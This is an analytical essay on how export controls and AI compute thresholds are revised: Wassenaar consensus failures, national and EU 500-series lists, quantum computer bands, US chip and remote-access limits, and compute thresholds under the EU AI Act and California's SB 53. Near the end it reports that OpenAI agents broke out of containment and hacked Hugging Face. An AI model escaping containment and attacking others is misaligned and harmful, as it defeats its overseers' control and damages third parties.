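Automatic expiry can also leave misleading text behind. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the biosensor entries about four months after they lapsed because they might confuse readers. In June 2026 its table still contained the satellite software more than three years after its expiry date, and the epoxy nearly ten years after. An exporter who reads the description but overlooks the date could apply for a licence that the law no longer requires.

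## What states do when consensus fails

The American control on satellite-imagery software apparently lapsed because Wassenaar did not adopt it. Several proposals also failed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but governments put those items on their own lists, often in nearly the same words, and have kept them there without a multilateral agreement.

### What Russia has blocked and what it has accepted

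Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can more easily learn what failed proposals covered than who objected to them. Brockmann and Héau write that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies. The Netherlands said in March 2023 that it would propose controls on equipment for making advanced chips, but its trade minister thought that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might object. Proposals on advanced chips themselves also failed. Besides politics, the speed of technical change was an obstacle, because a text can be partly outdated before members agree on it.

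Russia has also used the consensus rule to block the regimes' routine business. In 2023 it prevented agreement on chairs and public statements. It would accept so few countries as chair that Brazil chaired both the missile and nuclear regimes for overlapping periods. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the missile regime held no plenary in 2025 because of a dispute over who would chair it.

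Wassenaar members have agreed on changes to the control lists every year, and Russia had to accept each of them. Some commentators nevertheless conclude that the lists are frozen. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, for example, describes progress as "effectively stalled" by a Russian veto of new dual-use listings since 2022.

| Plenary | New controls | Other changes |
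|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Updates on high-performance electronics; clarifications on sonar and encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders | Clarifications on submersibles and chip materials |
| 2025 | None announced | Higher energy threshold for rechargeable batteries; revised laser power thresholds; two groups of items removed |

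The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reports that members "updated and improved" the control lists, and the statements for the next two years repeat the phrase. The table shows actual changes to the lists, although the phrase itself is routine diplomatic wording. The new battery threshold even loosened a control, since a battery must now store more energy for its weight before it needs a licence.

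The regimes have stalled only on adding a few technologies that governments consider strategically important. Two entries in the EU list show where agreement stopped. Entry 3D006 covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, an advanced type that improves control of the current. Wassenaar members agreed on it in December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Entry 3E505 covers the know-how for developing and producing chips with the same transistors, and no regime has adopted it. The war is probably the reason, though manufacturing know-how is also more valuable than design software and might have been harder to agree on anyway.

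### National lists with matching text

Spain added quantum computers to its national controls in May 2023. Japan and the Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced chipmaking equipment that summer, and Britain added quantum and semiconductor items in April 2024. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* also names France, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the states that adopted their own lists.

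Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state control an item missing from the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission, which publishes the national lists together. Article 10 lets other member states rely on those entries. If Finland lists a sensor and Portugal does not, Portuguese officials can invoke the Finnish entry to require a licence for a worrying shipment of that sensor, without first drafting their own entry.

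The arrangement leaves gaps because Portugal does not have to use this power. A buyer refused in Finland could try Portugal, and a company with factories in both countries must check two sets of rules. Hogan Lovells notes that the national lists can differ in language, legal form and coverage. The Commission was still publishing a compilation of them in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026), so the later EU-wide controls have not completely replaced them.

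### The American exception for countries with equivalent controls

On 6 September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). It covers quantum computers and their components, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around technology and machines that 3D-print metal. An American company needs a licence to export these items to any country, including allies, unless an exception applies.

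The main exception is called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). It authorises exports and re-exports to and among countries that have implemented equivalent national controls, and transfers within those countries, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing*. The bureau lists the eligible countries in a separate chart.

Eligibility for the licence exception depends on the item. If a country has an equivalent control on quantum computers but none on metal printers, an American company can ship a quantum computer there without applying for a licence, but would have to apply for one to ship a metal printer. The buyer could also resell the computer to another eligible country under the same exception.

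Other governments have a reason to copy the American text, because declining to adopt the control makes it harder for their companies to buy from the United States. A government that declines cannot block the control, although it could have at Wassenaar. The United States alone decides whether another country's control is equivalent, so the arrangement needs no vote.

The rule also lets companies in certain friendly countries keep receiving gate-all-around technology if they had begun development or production with it by 6 September 2024, provided the exporter reports once a year. Without this allowance, the rule could have interrupted existing projects in countries that had not yet passed matching controls.

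Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) calls the result a "new plurilateral control regime", meaning one among a limited group of countries. The regime produces common controls, but it has no plenary, founding document or agreed procedure for changing an entry.

### The EU's 500 series

In November 2025 the EU put the blocked items on its common list. The three digits in each item's code start with 5, instead of the 0 used for Wassenaar items, so officials call them the 500 series. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* describes new controls on quantum computers and their cooling systems and electronics, chipmaking and inspection tools, and materials for 3D printing. Hogan Lovells reports that this was the first time the EU list had included emerging technologies on which the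 regimes had not agreed.

The Commission extended the series a year later. According to AEB, the chipmaking entry 3B501 gained equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, making masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and cleaning single wafers. The electronics entry 3A501 gained more kinds of integrated circuit, power switches, and sensors that measure rotation. The Brussels Times reports that the 2026 update again rests partly on additional commitments that EU members accepted within Wassenaar.

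Under Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation, the Commission's changes to the control list must conform to obligations and commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes, so it cannot list whatever it considers dangerous. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual Use Export Control List* explains that a Commission white paper of January 2024 identified this article as a possible route for items that some regime members had blocked and others supported.

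The member states then made commitments for the Commission to implement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that on 23 May 2025 they reported that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. Its explanatory memorandum describes some of these as commitments that "have not yet been added to the control list" of the Arrangement.

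This reading of Article 17 is defensible. The article refers to what member states have accepted, and does not expressly say that the regime must have adopted the item. Regime commitments are also political undertakings that each state carries out on its own. But a Wassenaar control ordinarily requires consensus among 42 members. If the 26 EU states among them promise to control an item after the Arrangement has failed to agree on it, their membership seems to add nothing to the promise. Cyprus is the only EU state outside Wassenaar, which may be why the regulation says "also".

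Amending the regulation through the full legislative procedure, the alternative, would have taken longer. Neither Parliament nor the Council blocked the Commission's text, which gives the interpretation political support, but a court could still read the article differently.

### One item on several lists: the quantum computer

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. One that is large and accurate enough could break widely used encryption. Governments can worry about the trade in quantum computers even before such a machine exists, because a buyer could learn from smaller ones.

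A quantum computer with many qubits but frequent errors may be less useful than a smaller, more accurate one, so the drafters based the control on both the number of physical qubits and the error rate of the controlled-NOT. In this basic operation, the state of one qubit determines whether another flips. Only qubits that are connected, working and fully controlled count toward the total.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave quantum computers the number 4A906. The entry divides them into eight bands.

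| Physical qubits | Controlled if the error rate is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

Whether the entry covers a quantum computer depends on both its number of qubits and its error rate. At an error rate of 0.08 per cent, a machine with 100 qubits is controlled but one with 98 is not. At 0.3 per cent, a 400-qubit machine is controlled but a 150-qubit machine is not. The entry excludes quantum annealers, which can have thousands of qubits but are suited mainly to optimisation problems.

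Spain, Britain and the EU use the same scale, starting at 34 qubits. Governments drafting independently would be unlikely to choose the same eight bands, so the text almost certainly comes from the discussions at Wassenaar. The numbering also shows coordination, since the American 4A906 is 4A506 in the EU and the American gate-all-around entry 3E905 is 3E505. Britain first used its own number series and then, EMSNow reports, adopted entries similar to the 500 series in December 2025.

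American and French controls on quantum computers differ more in their legal consequences than in their thresholds. An American exporter first checks whether the buyer's country appears on the Bureau of Industry and Security's chart for the item, while a French exporter checks whether an EU general authorisation covers the destination. Two companies selling identical computers to the same customer may therefore face different paperwork, even though both control entries use the same qubit count and error rate.

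The controls also cover equipment and materials for making quantum computers. The EU list includes machines that test chips on wafers at least 100 millimetres wide at 4.5 kelvin or below, because many qubits work only near absolute zero. It also includes silicon in which isotopes other than silicon-28 and silicon-30 make up less than 0.08 per cent. The main such isotope is silicon-29, whose magnetic nuclei disturb some kinds of qubit.

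None of the entries gives a reason for starting the scale at 34 qubits. One possible reason is that ordinary computers can simulate smaller machines. Storing the complete state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers. At 16 bytes each, 34 qubits need about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server, while 50 qubits would need about 18 million gigabytes. If this was the reasoning, the starting point will become outdated as conventional computers gain memory. Without a published rationale, a government that wants to revise the number has no agreed test to apply.

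### Speed and uniformity among the willing

Supporters argue that states should not leave a dangerous technology uncontrolled just because one member objects. They also want companies in different countries to face the same rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2024 that a unified approach among like-minded countries makes controls more effective. A single EU entry improves on several national ones that differ in wording, and it also covers member states that never wrote a national list.

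The evidence that states move faster without consensus is mixed. Spain could act early because it needed no partner's consent. But the 500 series entered into force almost 22 months after the Commission's white paper, not much sooner than a Wassenaar change, which takes about two years when members accept it in the first year. Much of the 22 months went into establishing the procedure. The Commission adopted the text only three and a half months after the member states announced their commitments in May 2025.

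Uniformity is also limited. The United States, Britain, Japan and the 26 EU states in Wassenaar make up 29 of its 42 members. Some of the other 13, such as Canada, have adopted similar controls, but the group has no common obligation to keep its texts aligned. After the EU list changed, the Netherlands had to amend its national measures and apply the amendment retroactively to 15 November 2025. Each future revision could require several such corrections.

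Industry complains mainly about licensing. QuIC, a European quantum industry body, has asked for faster decisions and for South Korea to join the destinations covered by EU001, a general export authorisation that already includes Japan. South Korea's omission is awkward because the country belongs to Wassenaar and chaired its Plenary in 2026. The complaint about licensing is plausible, but Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls* that QuIC's paper contains no data on how long licences take, so the burden on companies is unknown.

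Critics also worry about legitimacy. Wassenaar says it targets no state or group of states, and its mixed membership makes this easier to believe. A list that only the United States and its partners support looks more like a tool of their rivalry with China. Brockmann and Héau observe that the small-group arrangements for chipmaking equipment have tended to follow American measures against China. Developing states already accuse the regimes of restricting peaceful technology, and they had no part in drafting these newer controls.

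Fewer countries outside the group could also adopt the new controls. Many countries outside Wassenaar copy its published list, partly because a broad group of states has accepted it. They have less reason to copy an American rule. However, the new entries may still spread through the EU list, which some non-members use as a model for their own. A country that copies the whole EU annex will adopt the 500 series too, unless its officials leave it out.

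### China's position as a producer outside the Arrangement

China is the most important country outside Wassenaar for these technologies. The South China Morning Post's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) describes it as a key producer of semiconductors and quantum computing components. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the newspaper that China had never applied to join. China held several rounds of talks with the Arrangement in the 2000s, the last in 2008. Its 2004 application to join the missile regime failed.

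China has borrowed from the regimes while criticising them. Its justice ministry has said that some of its controls, including those on drones, come from the Wassenaar list. In 2022 its foreign ministry accused certain countries of trying to turn existing regimes into a "new COCOM". Beijing can cite the growth of lists outside the regimes to support that accusation, although Russia's vetoes helped to cause that growth.

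China also uses export controls against European companies. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to 14 European organisations, including the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall and the semiconductor laboratory III-V Lab. The ban also bars people outside China from passing on Chinese-made dual-use items to them. The ministry described the ban as a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. A European company may now depend on two licensing systems, one for what it sells and another for the Chinese parts it buys.

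Chinese production also strengthens the case for decontrol on grounds of foreign availability. If a Chinese company sells a quantum computer in one of the controlled bands, a customer who is refused a European export licence may just buy from China instead. The legal texts behind the 500 series contain no test for how much Chinese supply would justify removing an item.

If China were admitted, its exports would no longer count as supply from outside the regime, and in principle China and the current members would control the same goods. But China would also gain a veto over additions to the list and removals from it. All 42 members would have to agree to admit it, and some would be reluctant to give a strategic rival that power.

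### Proposals for a successor regime

WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that in January 2024 American and European officials discussed another way round the veto, by excluding Russia or continuing the work without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". According to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies summarised in the article, Russia would not vote for its own removal, and it wants to stay because membership gives it status and lets it veto proposals that could harm its interests.

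The other members could set up a new body instead. Several American researchers and former officials have proposed a fifth regime alongside the existing four, or a replacement for Wassenaar. The new body could start with the entries governments have already added to their national lists, so its members would not have to negotiate every entry from scratch.

They would still have to agree on its purpose. Brockmann and Héau note that the proposals concentrate on national security and geopolitical competition, while Wassenaar was meant to prevent destabilising accumulations of arms. The disagreement over China dates back to at least 2000, when William Reinsch, an American under-secretary of commerce, told the Senate that the most advanced economies in Wassenaar saw China as "an important market, not a threat". The Dutch and Japanese controls suggest that some have moved closer to the American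 view, but equipment makers still earn a lot in China.

A successor would also need a decision rule. If it kept consensus, one member could still block a change, though perhaps for less hostile reasons than Russia's. Majority voting would be quicker, but a government that lost a vote might refuse to enact the result. The group would depend heavily on the United States. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Western embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 after US policy changed. It also reports no significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments, which suggests that many governments would rather add to Wassenaar than abandon it.

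### Removing an item that no regime ever listed

A government can usually remove an item from its own national list without anyone else's agreement, whereas deleting a Wassenaar entry requires all 42 participating states to agree. Spain or Britain could have dropped quantum computers from their lists at any time. But under the American exception, a country that deletes its control may no longer qualify as having an equivalent one, and American companies could then need licences to supply it. Raising a threshold carries the same risk. If Britain started its scale at 50 qubits, the US government would have to judge whether the two countries' controls were still equivalent.

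The United States can delete its own entry by publishing another rule. A company could also petition under the foreign availability procedure, but a successful petition might not decontrol the item, because the 2024 rule also controls these goods for foreign-policy reasons, which that procedure does not cover.

Removal from the EU list is less clear. No member state can delete a 500-series entry for its own exporters, because the common list binds all 27. The Commission can amend the list to reflect "any modifications" of the commitments that member states have accepted, so it could presumably delete the entry on quantum computers if all 27 withdrew their commitment. But the regulation does not specify what should happen if only one withdraws. One reading is that the common commitment has ended and the control should be removed. Another is that removal, like addition, requires the agreement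 of all 27, which would favour keeping old entries, as Wassenaar does.

Parliament and the Council could remove an item by amending the regulation themselves. They could also take back the European Commission's power to update the list, which would stop further additions but leave existing entries in force. The Commission asked in July 2026 to keep that power for another five years. It is also evaluating the whole regulation, and its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* invited comments until 15 October 2026, which gave companies a chance to ask for a removal procedure.

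If relations with Russia improved, Wassenaar could still adopt the quantum computer entry that Russia has kept off the common list. The control would then have a recognised procedure for revision and criteria that companies could cite. But members would also need consensus to remove the entry, so Russia could block its removal.

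## Updating compute thresholds for AI chips and models

A government that keeps a control outside the regimes can change its threshold without other governments' agreement. The United States has done this several times since 2022 with its limits on AI chips. Governments have also begun to write thresholds for AI models into law. These are based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses in training, when computers adjust a model's internal numbers, or weights, until it performs well.

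### The American chip limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first limits designed for AI chips on 7 October 2022. Wassenaar's measure, APP, does not count the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers mostly use, so the bureau created a new one. The new measure was a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if this figure was 4,800 or more and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

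A year later the bureau named this product total processing performance (TPP) and dropped the data-exchange condition, which had exempted fast chips with slower connections. The strictest tier now covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and high enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. The density test covers small, efficient chips that buyers could combine into a powerful system, much as they once clustered computers to get round the limits on them.

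Unlike APP, TPP can be used to rank chips for AI work. For the two hypothetical chips compared earlier, multiplying the 8-bit speeds by eight gives a TPP of 16,000 for chip A and 32,000 for chip B, which is the better chip for AI.

The bureau kept the limit at 4,800 in 2023, and its main changes since then have concerned memory chips, buyers, destinations and licensing policy. As chips get faster, a fixed limit covers more of the market every year. That may suit a government that wants to restrict a rival's computing power in absolute terms, but it also covers gaming chips. The bureau dealt with those through an exception. According to the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, an exporter could send China a chip above the limit after giving 25 days' notice if the maker had not designed or marketed it for data centres.

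In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its licensing policy for some data-centre chips, again without raising the threshold. It began to review applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. It also required an independent laboratory to confirm the technical capabilities of every shipment before it left the United States.

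### A limit on remote access

A company in China can also rent time on chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000.

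A data centre would reach that total with 750 of chip A or 375 of chip B. Operators must count linked data centres that share work as one, so they cannot stay below the limit by splitting a service between two buildings. The total does not depend on how fast each chip is, so it stays useful longer than a limit on the number of chips. But it is still a fixed amount of arithmetic, and developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount.

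The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Changing the 12,000,000 figure would presumably require another published rule.

### How fast one state can revise

| American rule | Announced | In force | Days |
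|---|---|---|---|
| First AI chip limits | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 | 14 |
| TPP and density tests | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 31 |
| Remote access | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 4 |

These intervals exclude the months officials spent drafting, so they are comparable with Wassenaar's transposition times, not its full revision cycle of two or three years. Even so, the bureau's 2023 revision came about a year after the original limits, faster than all but the quickest Wassenaar changes. The bureau saves time partly by taking comments after it makes a rule. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up data centres as the points most worth disputing.

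Updating chip limits quickly would achieve little if buyers could turn to suppliers outside American law. The American controls avoid much of this problem because they also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. Few governments can restrict foreign-made chips in this way, so the American record is a poor guide to what Spain or Britain could achieve by revising a chip limit on its own.

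The bureau has found it much easier to add rules than to remove them. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the previous administration had issued that January, but it did not repeal the rule. Exporters then could not tell which older requirements still applied, because the rule had rewritten some of them. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 that settled one such question by confirming that a licence requirement from November 2023 still covered the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China.

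The bureau sent a final rule on the subject for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The formal repeal came with the remote-access rule in November, 18 months after the announcement, and no other government could veto any of these steps.

### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the first US export control on AI model weights, numbered 4E091. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it without the developer's permission. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, summarises the control as covering closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

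Open-weight models were exempt regardless of size, in line with the older principle that export controls do not cover published information. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security limits the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The bureau also tied the control to the best open-weight model, because it did not intend to restrict closed models less powerful than one that anybody could already download, so AGORA describes the threshold as "adjustable".

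Suppose officials measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it, and a developer published a model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2×10²⁶ would then need no licence, while one trained with 4×10²⁶ still would. The threshold would have risen without a new rule, a petition or a finding of foreign availability. The developer could have been in any country, so a Chinese company could have freed American models from control by publishing a larger one of its own.

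The weakness of this design would be how it compares models. If an efficient open-weight model took 5×10²⁵ operations to train and matched a closed one that took 2×10²⁶, a test based on operations would keep the closed model under control even though an equivalent was freely available. Comparing models by performance would avoid this error, but officials would then have to choose the benchmarks.

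The control also applied outside the United States, to weights produced on chips subject to American export controls, including the weights of models that were later fine-tuned or compressed. Companies based in listed friendly countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a secure facility. A cloud provider that helped a foreign-owned customer train such a model was expected to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

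According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but its main compliance date was 15 May. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it. The November 2026 rule then deleted 4E091, so nobody knows how well a threshold linked to open-weight models would have worked.

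### Training compute in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, but can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model lacks those capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including its performance on tests and its number of users.

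Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, as it does for the dual-use list. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that the threshold can go up or down.

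California's law, SB 53, sets a firmer threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each model they release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

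The Commission can designate smaller models one at a time, but California's definition has no similar provision. If the most capable models fall below 10²⁶, California would have to change its law to cover them as frontier models.

### How better methods lower the compute a model needs

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers can reach the same ability with a sixth of the operations they needed a year before. If a capability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes:

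**C / 6ᵗ**

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6×10²³ |

If the training compute needed to reach a capability starts at California's threshold, it falls below the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months. After two years, a developer needs about 3×10²⁴ operations, a 36th of the original amount, and neither threshold covers a model trained with that amount.

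At this rate, the operations needed halve every 4.6 months and would fall about 45-fold during a Wassenaar revision of 25.5 months. Computer speed that doubles every 18 months rises less than threefold in the same time. Delegates could barely keep a computer limit current, so they could not have kept this one current.

The sixfold figure is an average, and progress on a particular dangerous skill may be slower or faster, though it is much less doubtful that the compute needed will fall than how quickly. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the capability would still need 1.1×10²⁵ operations after two years and would remain just within the EU's presumption.

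More efficient training also changes what the new limit on remote access allows. At 8-bit precision, an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 equals 1.5×10¹⁸ operations a second. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that, a customer at the limit would need more than five years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, but only about 54 days for 2.8×10²⁴. A capability that would take more than five years of computing under the limit today could therefore take less than two months in two years' time, even if the rule and the chips stay the same.

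Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has given evidence that capable models no longer need 10²⁶ operations to train. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, relays a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning, so the low figures do not result from leaving out later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the statement covers only most of the models, and that Anthropic's largest ones may well exceed 10²⁶.

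Under SB 53, most of those Claude models would therefore not count as frontier models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the compute threshold, but it would have to report only on each new frontier model, not on the smaller ones. It may publish reports on those anyway, though the law would not require it to. A rival that had trained only efficient models could fall outside the definition of a frontier developer.

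backslashN sees a wider problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Some of these plans assume that researchers can safely publish better training methods because only monitored data centres could use them. If a dangerous model needs fewer operations each year, groups of chips too small to monitor eventually become sufficient.

One alternative is to measure the trained model. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to set common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Better algorithms lower the loss, so this measure captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. However, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which California's definition includes and which can improve a model's abilities considerably. Kaplan considers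 loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

### Review once a year

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments review compute thresholds at least once a year. California has come closest to doing this, through SB 53, which requires its Department of Technology to assess the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The EU can amend its threshold "when necessary" but has no yearly deadline for reviewing it, and the US has changed its chip rules often but on no fixed timetable.

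California's department only has to review the threshold and send recommendations to the Legislature, which must pass a bill to change it. A new Californian law ordinarily takes effect the following January, and a faster one needs a two-thirds vote or another special route (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The department stopped accepting public comments for its first review at the start of June 2026. If it reports on time and the Legislature acts in 2027, a new definition would apply from January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would improve about 17-fold in those 19 months.

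The same calculation favours the EU procedure, but a threshold would still fall behind by a factor of about 1.6 during three months of scrutiny, or 2.4 during six, not counting the time the Commission spends preparing the act. The Commission could allow for this by setting a threshold suited to the date the act takes effect, as the Wassenaar negotiators did when they based a limit on chips that manufacturers had not yet produced.

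California's process has not yet produced a recommendation. The state's page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists yearly due dates from 2027 but no report so far. The state is also considering broader changes. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

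Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. If those standards applied to every developer, the state would depend less on an accurate compute threshold but would have many more companies to supervise. New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a change by California alone could leave developers with different tests in different states.

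### Fixed and relative thresholds

A legislature could avoid frequent amendments by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning compare fixed thresholds with a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. In 2023 the largest run in their data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5×10²⁵ operations, so the relative threshold would have been 5×10²⁴.

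They forecast how many models each rule would cover by projecting the world's total AI computing and dividing it among models of different sizes. One estimate put annual growth in that total at 3.4-fold and another at 6.3-fold. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, for a weighted average of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, divided between large and small models much as it had been from 2017 to 2023.

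| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Fixed at 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

The fixed thresholds cover more models every year, while the relative threshold covers a steady number that a regulator could plan for. The difference is smaller than it looks in the table, because the first two forecasts are cumulative and the last is yearly. At 14 to 16 models a year, the relative threshold would cover about 60 models over four years, not far below the 81 for a fixed threshold of 10²⁶.

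Kumar and Manning's forecast counts are too low because they used a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. The database also relies on outside estimates of training compute, which may push the counts up. Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If that is true of other developers, fewer models than forecast will cross the fixed thresholds.

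A threshold set relative to the largest training run limits the number of models covered, but it becomes outdated as a measure of any particular danger even faster than a fixed threshold. Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold a year while efficiency improves sixfold. After two years, the relative threshold has risen 16-fold, and the compute needed for a given capability has fallen 36-fold. A capability that initially required exactly the threshold amount of compute could then be reached with 1/576 of the relative threshold, compared with 1/36 of a fixed one.

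One company's training run could also change the duties of all the others. If the largest run were 10²⁷ operations, a model trained with 2×10²⁶ would be covered. A single run of 5×10²⁷ would raise the threshold to 5×10²⁶, and that model would no longer be covered, even though it had not changed. If the largest run were above 10²⁷, the Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would be outside the rule from the day they were released.

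Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to supervise the few developers with the largest projects has reason to raise its threshold as training runs grow, while one that wants to know about every model able to help build a biological weapon has reason to lower it as methods improve. SB 53 calls for a definition that "applies to foundation models at the frontier", which fits the first purpose, but it is also meant to prevent catastrophic harm, which fits the second. A regulator can use Kumar and Manning's counts to work out how many staff it needs, but not to identify which models are dangerous.

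California's instructions for the review make a purely relative threshold hard to adopt. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Under a relative rule, a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they rarely disclose. The state could instead publish a fixed figure each January, calculated from the previous year's largest run. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, but they would have to report their training compute to the state in confidence, including for models below the current threshold.

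## Keeping AI capability thresholds current as capabilities spread

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that its developer trained efficiently. Several AI companies therefore also set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them.

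### How developers word a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel kinds, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The threshold for known weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. The threshold includes no number comparable to a drone's endurance in minutes, so Anthropic's staff must judge whether a model's help is significant.

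For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Once a model can help with known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections, including programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

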